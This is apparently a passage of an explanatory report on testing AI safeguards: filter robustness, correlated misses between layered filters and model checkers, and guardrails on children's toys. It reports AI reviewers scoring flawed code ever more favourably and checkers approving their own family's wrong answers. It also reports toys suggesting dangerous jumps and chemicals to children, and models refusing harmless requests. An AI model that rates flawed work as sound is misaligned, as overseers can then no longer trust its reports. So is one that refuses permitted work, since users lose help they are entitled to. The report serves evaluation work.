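A safeguard also has to work on cases unlike those its developers used to build it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters on published test prompts and on 145 newly written ones. The most consistent filter's accuracy was 6.3 percentage points lower on the new prompts, while another's dropped from 91% to 34%. The second filter may have learned the published prompts during training, in which case the 91% does not measure how well it handles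 new ones.

Leaving a whole topic out of a filter's training is a stricter test. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested its filter this way on four topics. On three, the filter did about as well as a version trained on all the topics, but on copyright violations its accuracy fell to 62.2%.

A customer's question can also involve several rules that the deployer has tested only separately. For example, a gym customer who asks whether a bad knee is grounds for cancelling an online membership raises both a legal question and a medical one. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) examined 1,000 cases from working chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one company policy. Errors were about three times as common in these cases as in single-policy ones. If the gym's assistant receives the same mix of questions and fails on 5% of single-policy questions and 15% of the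 others, its overall failure rate is almost 10%, but a test with only single-policy questions would give a rate of 5%.

### What a second layer adds

Deployers often use several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose the three assistants would produce 2,000 wrong answers a month without safeguards. A filter that catches 90% of them leaves 200. If a second filter also catches 90%, and its misses are independent of the first's, 20 wrong answers reach customers.

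But suppose the second filter misses 80% of what the first missed. Then 160 get through, eight times as many. The second filter can still have a 90% catch rate of its own:

| | Second filter catches | Second filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter catches | 1,760 | 40 | 1,800 |
| First filter misses | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |

Two vendors could each truthfully advertise that their filter catches 90% of wrong answers. A deployer who multiplied the two failure rates would expect the filters together to catch 99%, but they would catch only 92%. To find this shortfall, the deployer has to run the second filter on the 200 wrong answers that got past the first, because separate tests don't measure how often both filters miss the same answer.

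The same calculation applies to a model and its checker. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts a formula from earlier research on software that fails on the same inputs. Let b be the chance that the model gets a particular question wrong, and t the chance that the checker misses that error:

P(wrong answer gets through) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss errors on the same questions that the model tends to get wrong. For example, suppose 10% of questions concern rules that changed recently. The model gets 60% of these wrong, and the checker misses 90% of those errors. On the remaining questions, the model gets 2% wrong, and the checker misses 10% of those errors. Across 1,000 questions, the model makes 78 errors. Multiplying the model's average error rate (7.8%) by the checker's average miss rate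 (18%) gives an estimate of 14 missed errors, but the checker actually misses about 56, of which 54 concern the changed rules.

Ghanem measures the dependence by dividing the checker's miss rate on the model's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. In this example the checker misses 72% of the model's errors but would miss only 18% of errors spread evenly over all the questions, so the ratio is about 4. A retailer could get the second set of errors by having employees write wrong answers. The two sets should be about equally plausible, because a model's mistakes may be harder for anyone to spot than those an employee makes up. Running another company's checker on both sets would help separate a shared blind spot from errors that are hard to notice.

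### Checkers that resemble the model

Like the model judges that Kim and colleagues studied, a checker may approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the relationship between the checker and the model being checked matters. The researchers had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions on nine sets of tasks. They compared models checking their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families.

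Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share that were right before checking. It assumes that the product keeps asking the model until the checker accepts an answer. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its checker accepts 95% of right answers. If the checker also accepts 70% of wrong answers, 76% of accepted answers will be right, a gain of 6 points. If it accepts only 20% of wrong answers, 92% of accepted answers will be right, a gain of about 22 points.

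Gains were generally largest when a model from another family checked the answers and smallest when a model checked its own. Checking helped less the more a model's solutions resembled the checker's own. Strong models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that came from themselves or other models in their family.

Shared blind spots may not be the whole reason. Some recent models check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model could add little. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 family. The gains were also largest in mathematics and logic, so a deployer shouldn't expect as much from checks on facts such as a cancellation period.

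Using different model families doesn't completely solve the problem. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups of AI agents that write and review code. One agent wrote a program. Over five rounds, four others judged its security, efficiency, correctness and readability, and the first agent revised it. All five normally ran on the same model. The researchers used 280 programming tasks designed to provoke security flaws and checked the resulting code with CodeQL, which searches for known types of flaw.

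The review reduced the overall rate of flaws by up to 50%. But in the code that the reviewers rated ready for use, several types of flaw persisted or became more common from round to round. The writing agent kept putting them back, while the reviewers gave increasingly favourable scores. Some of the same flaws, such as code that could send a web user to an attacker's site, became more common with several models.

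When Ganesh and colleagues mixed three models, with one writing the code and another reviewing it, particular flaws still grew. This is compatible with the larger gains Lu and colleagues found across families, because a checker can help on average and still miss one kind of error nearly every time. This growth may also come partly from how the agents worked together, since feedback from earlier rounds influenced later ones. A checker that sees each answer only once might behave differently.

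A safeguard that removes scattered errors but leaves common ones can therefore raise the homogenization ratio even though the products fail less often.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining different kinds of methods, such as human review, fixed rules and models with different training. Fixed rules can be very effective against a known failure. The retailer could block any answer that contains both "cancel" and "14 days". This would catch the false answer whenever the assistant used those words, but it would also block a correct statement that customers who cancel get their money back within 14 days.

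Deployers can also compare answers with a database of established facts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a medical checker of this type that caught 91.9% of harmful answers. About 19% of the answers it flagged were not harmful.

Human reviewers also miss errors. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts unchanged, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

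People do much better at some checking tasks. *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition software in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may notice a word that was transcribed wrongly more easily than an error in fluent advice. The order of work also matters because, as Ghanem points out, people who read the machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. An employee who looks up the cancellation period before reading the draft is a better check than one who reads the draft and asks whether it sounds right.

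### Toys that already had guardrails

In January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) examined the talking toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. The organisation, which reviews media for families, tested them with accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. It judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, even though all three had guardrails around sensitive topics.

Some of the unsuitable answers mentioned no forbidden subject that a simple filter could detect. When a tester whose stated age was 8 asked for more places to jump from, Miko 3's suggestions included a roof and a window. In another test, Bondu responded properly to statements about self-harm and flagged them for parents, but in the next exchange it gave guidance about dangerous household chemicals and did not flag it.

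The guardrails didn't make these toys safe, since 27% of the outputs were still unsuitable. The testers couldn't measure how much the guardrails helped, because they had no version of the toys without guardrails. If 30% of the outputs would have been unsuitable without them, the guardrails removed 10% of the failures. If 90% would have been, they removed 70%. The testers also chose many of the questions to probe sensitive topics, so the result doesn't mean that 27% of an ordinary child's conversations go wrong.

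Common Sense Media blames the failures on the practice of adding child-safety layers to models trained on adult content. That is plausible, but Common Sense Media didn't test it in its assessment. A toymaker could test it by sending the same questions to its model with the guardrails on and off, and to a second model. Judging FoloToy's "rigorous review" of its bear would also require matching tests from before and after the review.

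### What it means when a safeguard works

Suppose the phone company adds one sentence about the 30-day rule to its system prompt, and wrong answers about cancellation fall from 60% to 2%. The model's provider will argue that the company could have prevented the failure. The company will reply that it had to correct a defect in the model.

Both can be right, because changing either the model or the prompt could remove the failure, as in the interaction between model A and integration P.

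A medical chatbot's errors can come from both a gap in the deployer's safeguard and the model's tendency to fabricate. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, researchers gave ChatGPT a document of frequently asked questions to use when answering patients. Fabrications became much rarer, and four of the five that remained occurred where the document lacked the information. The researchers could have written a fuller document, but the model could also have replied that it had no answer, as the cancer chatbots often did.

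*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* divides fabrications into those caused by poor prompts and those caused by the model itself. The division helps testers decide what to test, but a case like this belongs in both groups.

Testing rival models without the safeguard can help to decide how much weight each argument deserves. Only the amount by which this model's failure rate exceeds theirs points to a defect in this particular model.

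It also matters whether the model could have had the information. No provider can train a model on the gym's opening hours for next week, so supplying them is an ordinary part of building the product. But if the gym supplies the correct page and still needs a filter because the model adds the nonexistent Form C-12, the filter is correcting the model's error.

The third thing to measure is how much work the safeguard takes and how many correct answers it blocks. Adding a sentence to a prompt takes little work, so a deployer has little excuse for leaving it out. If the safeguard blocks a tenth of all correct answers, or needs an employee to read every message, the argument that the deployer could reasonably have prevented the failure is much weaker.

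A working safeguard may also not show whether the failure came from the model. An output filter that replaces "14 days" with "30 days" will work equally well whether the old rule came from the weights, the system prompt or an outdated help page. To find the source, the company has to switch the filter off and test each of these separately.

### Safeguards that cause shared failures

A safeguard can also be the shared component that makes several products fail. Suppose the retailer, the phone company and the gym all use the same input filter. A retail customer asks how to kill moths in a wool rug, a phone customer asks how to kill a frozen app, and a gym member asks which exercise will kill her legs. All three assistants refuse because the filter reacted to the word "kill", but a reporter who sees the refusals may blame the model.

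*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes the same general problem, in which a filter focuses on alarming words and ignores their context. One remedy is to judge the answer rather than the question, since advice about moths is harmless however the customer asks for it. *Safe responses matter* (2026) takes this approach, but its filter uses the model's internal calculations. A deployer using an ordinary API receives only text, so it would need a different filter for the finished answer.

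A model can refuse harmless requests without any filter. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B refused to build a website because it would contain "debatable content". Across the study's 21 models, how often a model refused harmless requests barely correlated with how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. A deployer therefore can't assume that frequent refusals of harmless requests make its product safer.

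Switching the filter off shows how many refusals come from the filter and how many from the model. Suppose the filter blocks 91 of 1,000 harmless questions, and the model refuses 2% of the remaining 909, or about 18. Customers then see about 109 refusals. Removing the filter would reduce that to 20, while using a model that never refused harmless questions would reduce it only to 91.
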